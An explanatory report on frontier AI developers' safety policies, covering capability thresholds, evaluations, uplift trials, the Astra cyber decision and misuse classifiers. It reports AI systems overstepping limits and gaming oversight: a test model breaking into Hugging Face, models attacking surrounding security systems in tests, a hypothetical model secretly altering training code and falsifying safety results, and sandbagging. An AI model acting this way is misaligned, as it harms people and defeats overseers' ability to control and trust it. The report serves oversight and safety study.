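# Safeguards against catastrophic harm from frontier AI: what developers' safety policies can do and how they are changing

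## What a frontier safety policy is and what it guards against

A frontier safety policy is a document in which a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, sets out how it will keep those models from causing a catastrophe. It describes which abilities would make a model dangerous and what protections the company will have ready when a model acquires them. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The first such policy appeared in 2023 as a voluntary promise. California now requires large developers to publish one, but each company still writes its own and can change it.

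### From training to release

A frontier model is a very large neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. Developers start with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing and code, and a program adjusts the weights after each error. The main danger at this stage is theft, since whoever copies the weights can run the model and remove any safeguards. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the program shifts the weights toward whatever scored well. This can leave the model with aims that nobody chose, and it often means giving a capable system tools and a computer to practise on. Staff test the model during and after training, and the model may use dangerous abilities while being tested for them. Employees then use the model inside the company, where it can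 affect code, data and the training of its successor. Finally, the company releases the model, either by selling access to it on the company's own servers or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. From then on, strangers with bad intentions can use it too.

Developers now sort their safeguards by these stages. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI plans to contain models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, test their alignment and watch them closely once employees use them, and add protections against misuse when customers get access. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls the general approach defence-in-depth, which means that a developer layers several imperfect safeguards so that the failure of one does less damage.

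An incident in 2026 showed why the stages before release matter. While OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, the model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. No customer had access to the model, so rules that took effect only at release would not have applied to it.

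### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is harm done by people who use a model to help carry out an attack. Suppose someone with an undergraduate degree in biology wants to grow and spread a known pathogen. Much of the written science is public, but this person lacks an experienced colleague who can look at a failed experiment and explain what went wrong. A sufficiently able model could fill that role for the price of a subscription. The main concern is uplift, which is how much more likely or able someone is to cause harm with the model than without it. If a search engine would have helped just as much, the model provides no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming.

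Loss of control is harm done by a model that acts against its developer's intentions and that people cannot reliably correct or stop. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic places the nearest version of this danger inside AI companies. For example, a model might write much of the code a developer uses to train and test its next model, and reinforcement learning might have left it with an aim that nobody intended. It could secretly change the training code so that its successor shares that aim, and alter the test results so that the successor looks safe. Nobody would be hurt right away, but the developer would trust, and soon sell, a system whose safety evidence is false. This would raise the odds of a later disaster in a way that may be hard to reverse.

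The two dangers call for different safeguards. Vetting customers does not stop a model from sabotaging its own developer, and a perfectly obedient model would help a bioterrorist. Some abilities increase both dangers, though. A model that can find unknown flaws in software could help a criminal break into a bank, or it could get around the sandbox and monitoring that its developer relies on. OpenAI warns in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if a model with strong cyber abilities bypassed its safeguards, it could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk.

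METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The most common concerns were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The policies of Meta and of G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, covered only cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, so they left out loss of control.

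### How much harm counts as catastrophic

Developers and lawmakers use the word "catastrophic" for harms of very different sizes. The most exact definition is in California's SB 53, a law of September 2025 whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies. A catastrophic risk there is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

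- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

Summaries sometimes miss that the statute's definition requires both a certain size of harm and a certain route to it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, for example, lists the casualty figure and the three routes as four alternatives, which would make the definition much broader than it is. The statute excludes harm that builds up over many small incidents, and political manipulation is not one of the three routes. It also exempts lawful activity of the federal government and information that anyone could find in much the same form without an AI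 model.

OpenAI set a much higher threshold in April 2025. Under its definition, "severe harm" means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, which is at least two hundred times the Californian figure. To track a danger closely, OpenAI also requires a plausible causal path to the harm, a way to measure the relevant ability, an outcome that people could not already bring about with the tools of about 2021, and harm that is either immediate or irreversible. A drawback of requiring measurability is that a danger nobody yet knows how to test for gets less formal attention, however large it is. OpenAI keeps a second list for such dangers, which in 2025 included a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and resist shutdown.

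Anthropic gives no figures for what counts as catastrophic. It uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". This avoids an arbitrary threshold, but it leaves outsiders no way to show whether a given event qualifies. The closest Anthropic comes to a measure is a footnote on new biological and chemical weapons, which mentions consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

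Four invented events show how far the definitions come apart.

| Event | SB 53 | OpenAI's "severe harm" | Anthropic's plain meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a model's expert-level help, a group releases a pathogen that kills 300 people | Yes | No, too few deaths | Probably not |
| Criminals direct a model step by step in a cyberattack that does $5 billion of damage to property | Probably not, since people supervised it | No, too little damage | Probably not |
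| A model with no human oversight carries out a cyberattack that does $300 billion of damage to property | Yes | Yes | Only if it destabilises global systems |
| With a model's expert-level help, a group starts a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most people would call the second event a disaster, but it probably falls outside all three definitions. Developers' safeguards can still help against such attacks. OpenAI notes that its safeguards also address harms below its threshold, and a filter that blocks help with the largest cyberattacks will block some smaller ones. But the definition determines which abilities a company tests for and which test results oblige it to act.

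Both companies handle the legal definition in separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to satisfy Californian and European rules, has a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion, while the Preparedness Framework keeps its own threshold. A reader who sees OpenAI call a risk "severe" therefore has to check which document the word comes from.

### If a model can do this, that must be in place

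Nearly all of these policies rest on a promise that if a model can do X, the company will have safeguards Y in place before it goes further. Going further can mean releasing the model or continuing to develop it. OpenAI has two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. It may not release a model that reaches High to customers until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risk. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. In 2025, OpenAI promised that if it had not yet worked out what those safeguards should be, it would halt development until it had.

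METR proposed the idea in 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policy". Anthropic was the first company to adopt one, and version 1.0 took effect on September 19, 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a later version, restates the original promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk below acceptable levels. OpenAI followed with its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined later. METR had three policies to compare in August 2024 and twelve by December 2025.

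Conditional promises spread because companies could make them without knowing when models would become dangerous, which nobody knew in 2023. A company that expected trouble in two years could make the same promise as one that expected it in twenty. The promise also requires little of a company until a model meets the condition. That made it attractive, but it is also a weakness, because companies made these commitments while the demanding part still looked distant. As late as April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. Less than a year and a half later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was its first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

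The promise protects people only if three conditions hold. Tests must reveal the dangerous ability before it does harm, someone must know how to build the safeguard, and the company must wait if the safeguard is late, even if its competitors don't. The first condition failed in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had a monitoring system, but the company had misjudged the model and did not think it needed to turn the system on.

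### What the policies contain, and who has one

METR found nine elements that recur across the policies. The figures below are for December 2025 and are out of twelve.

| Element | What the developer sets out | Policies with it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | The levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards | 9 |
| Model weight security | How it will prevent theft of the weights | 11 |
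| Deployment mitigations | How it will stop users from drawing on dangerous abilities | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will hold back a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building the model | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | How its tests will bring out everything the model can do | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | When it will test, and how often | 9 |
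| Accountability | Who will oversee the policy, inside and outside the company | 12 |
| Policy updates | How it will revise the policy | 12 |

Elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, is the least common of the nine elements, and five of the twelve policies made no commitment to it. It is more important than its rarity suggests, because a threshold is useful only if the test for it is accurate. If testers prompt a model poorly or give it too few tools, they will conclude that it lacks an ability it has, and the safeguards for that ability will not be triggered. A company can satisfy the three elements found in every policy without ever delaying a product.

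The twelve developers are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Six of them (Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had all nine elements. Cohere had four. Its policy had no thresholds or conditions for halting, and much of it concerns more ordinary harms such as insecure code and discriminatory outputs. METR's list includes no Chinese developers, nor the French company Mistral. Twenty companies had made the Seoul commitment by then, so at least eight of them had no policy on the list.

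METR recorded whether each policy contained certain elements, so these counts don't measure whether companies kept to them. Some of the policies have also changed since METR read them. It read version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which had reached version 3.4 by July 2026.

### Four tests of feasibility

Almost any safeguard sounds sensible in a company's policy. Four questions help distinguish the safeguards developers could put in place right away from those they can only hope to achieve.

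Some safeguards are working engineering, and others are closer to research goals. One of the latter is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power rely on such arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It also calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. No developer could currently comply with a policy that required a complete safety case.

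*Is it affordable?* A safeguard may use computing power, cause delays, or make the model turn down honest customers' requests. Published figures for these burdens are rare, but there is one for a type of monitoring that OpenAI made compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models after the Hugging Face breach. The system checks every token (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) and should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin puts the overhead at roughly 20% of computing power. That is a large cost for a company whose main expense is computing. OpenAI has chosen to pay it, so the monitoring counts as affordable, at least for a developer of that size.

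A developer can adopt some safeguards alone, such as monitoring its own models. A long pause is different because the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. Anthropic argues that if one developer stops while the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace. Its 2026 policy therefore separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic declines to commit to the recommendations unilaterally. This argument is convenient for a company that would rather keep going, but it could still be right.

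*Can outsiders verify it?* Anyone can read a company's policy, but very few people can check whether the company follows it. Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the risks from its models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes these reports but points out that they still depend largely on what the company reports about itself. OpenAI's monitoring does well on the first three questions but poorly on this one. The public learned from OpenAI itself that the monitoring system was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face.

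## Capability thresholds and the tests that trigger safeguards

A developer that promises safeguards for dangerous models has to find out when a model becomes dangerous. Companies first imagine how a catastrophe might happen and work out which abilities a model would need to make it possible. They then test their models for those abilities and decide what the results mean.

### From a threat scenario to a decision

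A capability threshold describes a model that removes the main obstacle to causing severe harm. For a biology graduate who wants to spread a known pathogen, that obstacle is probably practical laboratory skill. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives the plainest account of how to set a threshold. Google identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then sets the threshold at the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause harm by one of those paths.

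Nobody can test directly whether a model would help a terrorist succeed, so developers use substitutes, such as exam questions about failed experiments, long computer tasks, sessions in which experts try to get dangerous help, and trials with volunteers. Each test covers part of the scenario, and someone has to judge what the combined results show about the risk. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which senior leadership can accept or reject. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

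The companies also test on different schedules. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before it first releases the model to outsiders, and repeats the assessment for later versions only if they have become capable enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. OpenAI tests during development as well as before release. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models did.

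### The thresholds side by side

Anthropic's policy page listed version 3.4, from July 2026, as current on December 2, 2026. Google's version 3.1 dates from April 2026, and OpenAI's version 2 from April 2025. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its policy, but in September OpenAI still used the version 2 definitions to classify Astra.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
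|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | **Known weapons:** significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using weapons that could cause a catastrophe. **Novel weapons:** a substitute for the rare specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | **High:** meaningful help for novices in creating known threats. **Critical:** helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention | **Tracked:** help for people with low to medium resources that creates a material risk of significant harm. **Critical:** help for the same people that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
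| Cyberattack | No threshold | **High:** automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. **Critical:** finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | **Critical:** enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
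| Automated AI research | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | **High:** as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer. **Critical:** a superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | **Critical:** has substantially accelerated AI progress, or can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
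| Misalignment | A model with wide access, heavy responsibilities and enough skill at deception that it could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to much higher odds of a later catastrophe | No threshold; OpenAI studies autonomy, deliberate underperformance and the undermining of safeguards as research topics | **Tracked:** enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google cannot rule out the model seriously undermining human control |

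Google's Tracked levels cover less severe harms and trigger proportionately lighter safeguards. Google also has an exploratory threshold for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale.

The companies agree most closely on biology, where all three worry about a model that makes up for a person's lack of expertise. But they compare that help with different baselines. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021, Google uses a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, in its threshold for novel weapons, uses the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline matters because models improve in small steps. If a developer compared each model only with the one before it, it might never find much uplift, even as the total uplift became very large.

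The policies differ most on cyberattacks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls it odd that Anthropic excludes them from its core dangers, though he acknowledges the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own. That argument fits Anthropic's narrow definition of catastrophe. But cyber abilities are also relevant to loss of control, so a threshold for them could be useful even if no cyberattack by itself would cause a global catastrophe.

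OpenAI has no misalignment threshold because it requires an ability to be measurable before formally tracking it. It still requires a report on safeguards against misalignment when a model reaches a High or Critical capability level in another area.

### Drawing out a model's full ability

Elicitation is meant to get a model to perform as well in a test as it could for a determined user. Testers give the model suitable tools, write better instructions, let it reason for longer, and run it in software that lets it try something, see the result and try again.

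Allowing repeated attempts can change a test's result. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of producing a working exploit on each independent attempt. A tester who runs it once will probably see it fail. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. An attacker who can check whether an exploit works can try again after each failure.

In a review of its first year under its safety policy, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, including taking the best of several attempts and letting the model reason in writing before it answered. The company thought it unlikely that these omissions had led it to underestimate the model's abilities by much, and said it would track such omissions in future.

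Google's approach to testing a model's abilities depends on the danger. It makes its misuse tests conservative because attackers may put far more effort into drawing out those abilities than its testers do. For AI research, it doesn't expect anyone to work harder at using models than its own staff, so it may also use evidence of how much its own research has sped up.

Developers test models at intervals, so a model could pass a threshold between two tests. To address this, Google uses early-warning evaluations, which estimate how close a model is to a dangerous level. It also sets an alert threshold below the critical one, meant to signal that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The gap between the two thresholds is the safety buffer.

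Suppose a company believes that a score of 80% on a test corresponds to a dangerous ability, and that models gain about 15 points between assessments. An alert at 60% would leave some margin. But if models started gaining 30 points, one that scored 55% could pass the danger level before the next test. Google says it may respond to faster progress by testing more often or changing the alert. It may also change the alert after a model triggers it, if the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This could correct a badly set alert, but it also lets the company turn off one that a model has just triggered.

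Buffers depend on forecasting, which has gone badly. Anthropic's original policy called for a buffer of six times the effective compute (the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently training uses it). The company found it couldn't predict models' abilities well enough to tell whether a buffer was that large, and in 2024 it replaced the number with informal estimates of how models would improve.

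### Measuring uplift with people

An uplift study tests how much a model helps people with tasks involved in misuse. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare how well the two groups do. Randomisation matters because people who choose to use a model may already be more skilled or more motivated.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the most direct recent trial in biology. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did better on four of the five individual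 tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

That range includes both a small reduction in success and more than a doubling of it. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists within a few weeks. It is much weaker evidence that those models gave no dangerous help, and it provides little evidence about the models of late 2026.

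An earlier trial shows how much the choice of task matters. For its Claude Opus 4 system card in May 2025, Anthropic had small groups write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Language models are better suited to writing plans than to laboratory work, and a good plan doesn't give anyone the manual skill to carry it out. Laboratory trials therefore give a developer better evidence about the actual threat, but they are slow, and companies had already released newer models by the time Hong and colleagues published.

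### How Astra crossed a threshold

One working exploit shows that a model can write exploits, but showing that it can't is much harder, because each failure might be due to poor elicitation or the wrong task. As models approach a threshold, developers therefore often can no longer make a convincing case that a model isn't dangerous, even though they haven't proved that it is.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after several days of internal tests and expert assessment, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High. Without waiting for a firm answer, OpenAI paused uses of Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.

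On September 1, OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because a model may have seen the solutions in its training data, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version too. During the test, it also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

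Experts then tried Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra combined newly discovered flaws into an attack that could take over a computer when its browser opened a file. It also found a way to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release two days later.

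This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but matching it to the definition still took some judgement. The definition refers to "many" well-defended critical systems and flaws "of all severity levels", while the published examples cover a browser, the engine inside a browser and one operating system. OpenAI took the more cautious reading, though it could have argued that these examples fell short of "many". By then it had already treated the model as possibly Critical for about three and a half weeks.

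Anthropic had made a similar decision in May 2025, when it applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for biological weapons. Since 2024, Anthropic's policy had required the company to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the thresholds. This rule is sensible when tests are weak, because uncertainty then leads to more protection. It also means that when a developer announces that it "cannot rule out" a capability, the public learns more about what the developer has managed to exclude than about what the model can do.

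### When does AI double the speed of AI research?

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is unusual because it partly measures the company rather than a model. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its researchers and engineers at competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the speed it would otherwise have, and twice the speed of the best extended period before AI contributed much to the work. For this second test, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the speed-up, so a doubling caused only by new data centres would not count. The trend must also seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

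"Twice as fast" here means fitting two normal years of progress into one. If in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 3 × 3, or 9 times. Over two such years it grows 9 × 9, or 81 times. Doubling the rate of progress therefore requires 81-fold growth in one year, rather than the 18-fold growth you get by doubling nine.

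The example also shows how much AI would have to contribute. If computing power still grows threefold, efficiency has to grow 27-fold (3 × 27 = 81), which is three normal years of efficiency gains in one year. Anthropic warns against confusing this with doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily bring twice the progress. Experiments may have to wait for computers, and researchers may already have made the easiest discoveries.

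OpenAI's Critical level requires an even larger speedup. It is reached when a gain like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 model takes a fifth of the time, or about four weeks. If OpenAI's normal growth were also 9-fold a year, five times that rate would mean 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold growth in a year. The two companies use different baselines, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but AI could speed up research enough to pass Anthropic's threshold while remaining far below OpenAI's.

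Anthropic has reworded its threshold for AI research several times since adding it in 2024. In March 2025, it split the threshold into two levels, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatically speeding up progress. Version 3.0 of its policy, released in February 2026, described compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean either twice the progress or twice the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant twice the progress.

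In the July revision, Anthropic decided that the threshold should not count cases where AI only keeps progress from slowing down. Suppose progress would have slowed to 3-fold growth a year because researchers were running out of good ideas, but AI tools kept it at 9-fold. AI would have doubled the rate of progress, since 3-fold annual growth takes two years to reach 9-fold, but the trend would show no acceleration. The threshold is meant to identify the start of a feedback loop in which AI makes AI research faster and faster, and in this case progress might just continue at its usual pace. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

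The threshold is hard to test because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed in 2026 without its own models. But Anthropic chose the harder-to-meet readings among those it considered in April and July, and did so as its models were getting closer to the threshold. A company can have good reasons for a clarification that also suits it, so outside opinions matter here.

A dispute over whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold began soon afterwards. In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic was less confident, giving a central estimate just under two and saying it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

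METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data. Its central estimate, as reported in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase.

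Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The estimate supports that conclusion, but its range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to show whether Anthropic was above or below the threshold of 2. The public also can't see most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors.

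On November 10, Anthropic announced in a share prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The statements are compatible because the threshold covers expected as well as observed progress. They also show that the result now depends little on testing any particular model.

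### Where thresholds and tests fall short

Much of the wording is open to interpretation, including "significant" help and progress that has accelerated "substantially". Two honest teams could disagree about the same results, and the company with a product to release makes the decision. Google admits that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that it would rather require a strong argument than a fixed list of tests. It concedes that developers may then have very different ideas of what makes an argument strong.

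There is a good case for flexibility, because a precise rule can set the wrong threshold. Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. By 2024, the company had decided that this ability, at the level it had described, didn't justify the safeguards attached to it. However, OpenAI's definitions for cyberattacks show that more detail is possible, and outsiders could more easily examine the Astra decision because OpenAI published both the definition and some of the evidence.

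Tests can also become saturated, meaning that models score so high that the tests can no longer show how capable they are. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 model 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but had to base this judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's own best task-based tests of automated research had saturated by August.

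Developers respond by writing harder tests, as OpenAI did with its new set of browser flaws, or by looking at what happens in actual work. Anthropic now relies heavily on signs that its research is speeding up. Such evidence is more realistic and has no top score for a model to reach, but much of it arrives only after the ability is in use. It can also be weak. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February 2026 conclusions about automated research, which drew partly on a staff survey. Anthropic had said that month that ruling out its older threshold required more subjective judgement than it would like, so it wrote reports on the risk of sabotage for its most capable models, whether or not they had crossed the threshold.

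The hardest problem is that a model may recognise a test. Test tasks can look artificial, and a model that notices may behave better than it would in real use. It may also deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer could then rely on a low score and leave out safeguards that the model's real abilities require. This mostly affects reassuring results, since a model can't write a working exploit unless it has the ability to do so.

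OpenAI's tests of Astra show why good behaviour in a test is hard to interpret. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI set up tasks in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. We can't tell from this result alone whether training made Astra better behaved, which is the simplest explanation, or whether Astra recognised the test and held back.

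OpenAI's policy for sandbagging is to find a test that overcomes it, or to assume that the model's true ability is at the upper end of the plausible range. That rule is reasonable if someone suspects a problem, but a model that sandbags well may give no reason for suspicion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and may have stronger hidden abilities. Anthropic's policy also recommends very high standards of evidence once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, because a model might then be able to manipulate the evidence as well as the test.

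## Stopping users from misusing a deployed model

A company can still sell access to a model after finding a dangerous ability in it, as OpenAI did with Astra. The company then has to stop the few customers who want help with an attack, without getting in the way of everyone else. If the biology graduate from the earlier example opened an account and asked why an attempt to grow a pathogen had failed, several safeguards might keep the model from helping. All of them depend on the model's weights staying on servers that the developer or its partners control.

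### What a dangerous request has to get past

In refusal training, developers reward a model for declining harmful requests and answering harmless ones. This stops many casual attempts at misuse and adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model. But a user can manipulate the same network that decides whether to refuse. An input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to withhold is called a jailbreak. The model also can't reliably tell who is asking, and someone working on a vaccine might ask the graduate's question word for word.

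Developers add classifiers, separate AI models that score the user's message and the main model's answer for signs of misuse. When the score is too high, the system blocks the answer or hands the request to a weaker model. A user who has talked the main model into helping still has to get past the classifier. But classifiers must work fast enough not to hold up customers, they mostly judge one conversation at a time, and they cover only the subjects their developer has chosen. The classifiers Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 at first covered only biological weapons, according to the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

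Anthropic also monitors conversations after they end. This monitoring is slower and can use more computing power on each case because no customer is waiting, but by then the user already has the answer. Anthropic also has outside firms watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. When they find one, a language model writes many variations on it, and Anthropic trains its classifiers on those, aiming to fix the vulnerability within days or weeks.

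To find misuse that stretches over many requests, a company has to keep the conversations. Anthropic began storing all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from businesses, when it released the model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Some customers objected. By September, Anthropic was developing a system that leaves the data on the customer's own cloud servers, where by default the customer does any human review. Under Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, eligible customers can use the model with no retention until that system is ready, so Anthropic can't search their past conversations for an attack it missed.

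Identity checks give a company the name of the person behind an account, which no text filter can provide. They deter people who don't want their name attached to a request, but accounts can be stolen after verification, and a verified scientist can still have bad intentions. A company that finds misuse can suspend the account, though the user may open another or go to a competitor.

In the most serious cases, the company can go to the authorities. Under OpenAI's governance framework, response teams investigate a safety incident, then consider whether the law requires a report and, if not, whether to contact someone outside the company anyway. These decisions can be very hard. In February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned an account the previous June over violent content and had considered alerting Canadian police, but decided the case did not meet its threshold for a referral. The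 account's owner later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

### How Anthropic trains its classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method that Anthropic still builds on. It starts with a constitution, a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content in ordinary language. The one for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then writes requests and answers of both kinds. Software translates and rephrases these examples and combines them with known jailbreak techniques. The researchers add harmless text from contractors and train language models to tell allowed content from forbidden content.

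The allowed list is meant to limit wrongful refusals, since a classifier trained only on forbidden examples might block anything that mentions chemicals. If a new danger appears, the researchers can edit the lists and generate new training data.

The classifier for answers produces a score after every token that estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. The system can therefore show customers an answer as the model generates it, and cut it off partway through if necessary.

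In this first design, one classifier read the request and another read the answer on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless when read without the request. The new classifier was harder to defeat but cost 50% more to run.

To reduce the compute needed for filtering, the researchers had a small model check every exchange and pass about 10% of them to a larger model, which made the final decision. The small model could flag many harmless exchanges without disrupting users, because a flag only led to a closer check. It used about a third as much compute per exchange as the larger model but handled ten times as many exchanges, so it still accounted for about 77% of the total compute. OpenAI has used a similar arrangement, in which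 a fast first filter checks only whether a conversation is about biology.

The final version replaces the small model with a linear probe. While a language model works on an answer, it computes a great many internal numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each of these by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to get a score for harm. The main model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. The researchers smooth its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't set it off. If the smoothed score is high enough, a language-model classifier also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two:

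final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

### How well the classifiers work

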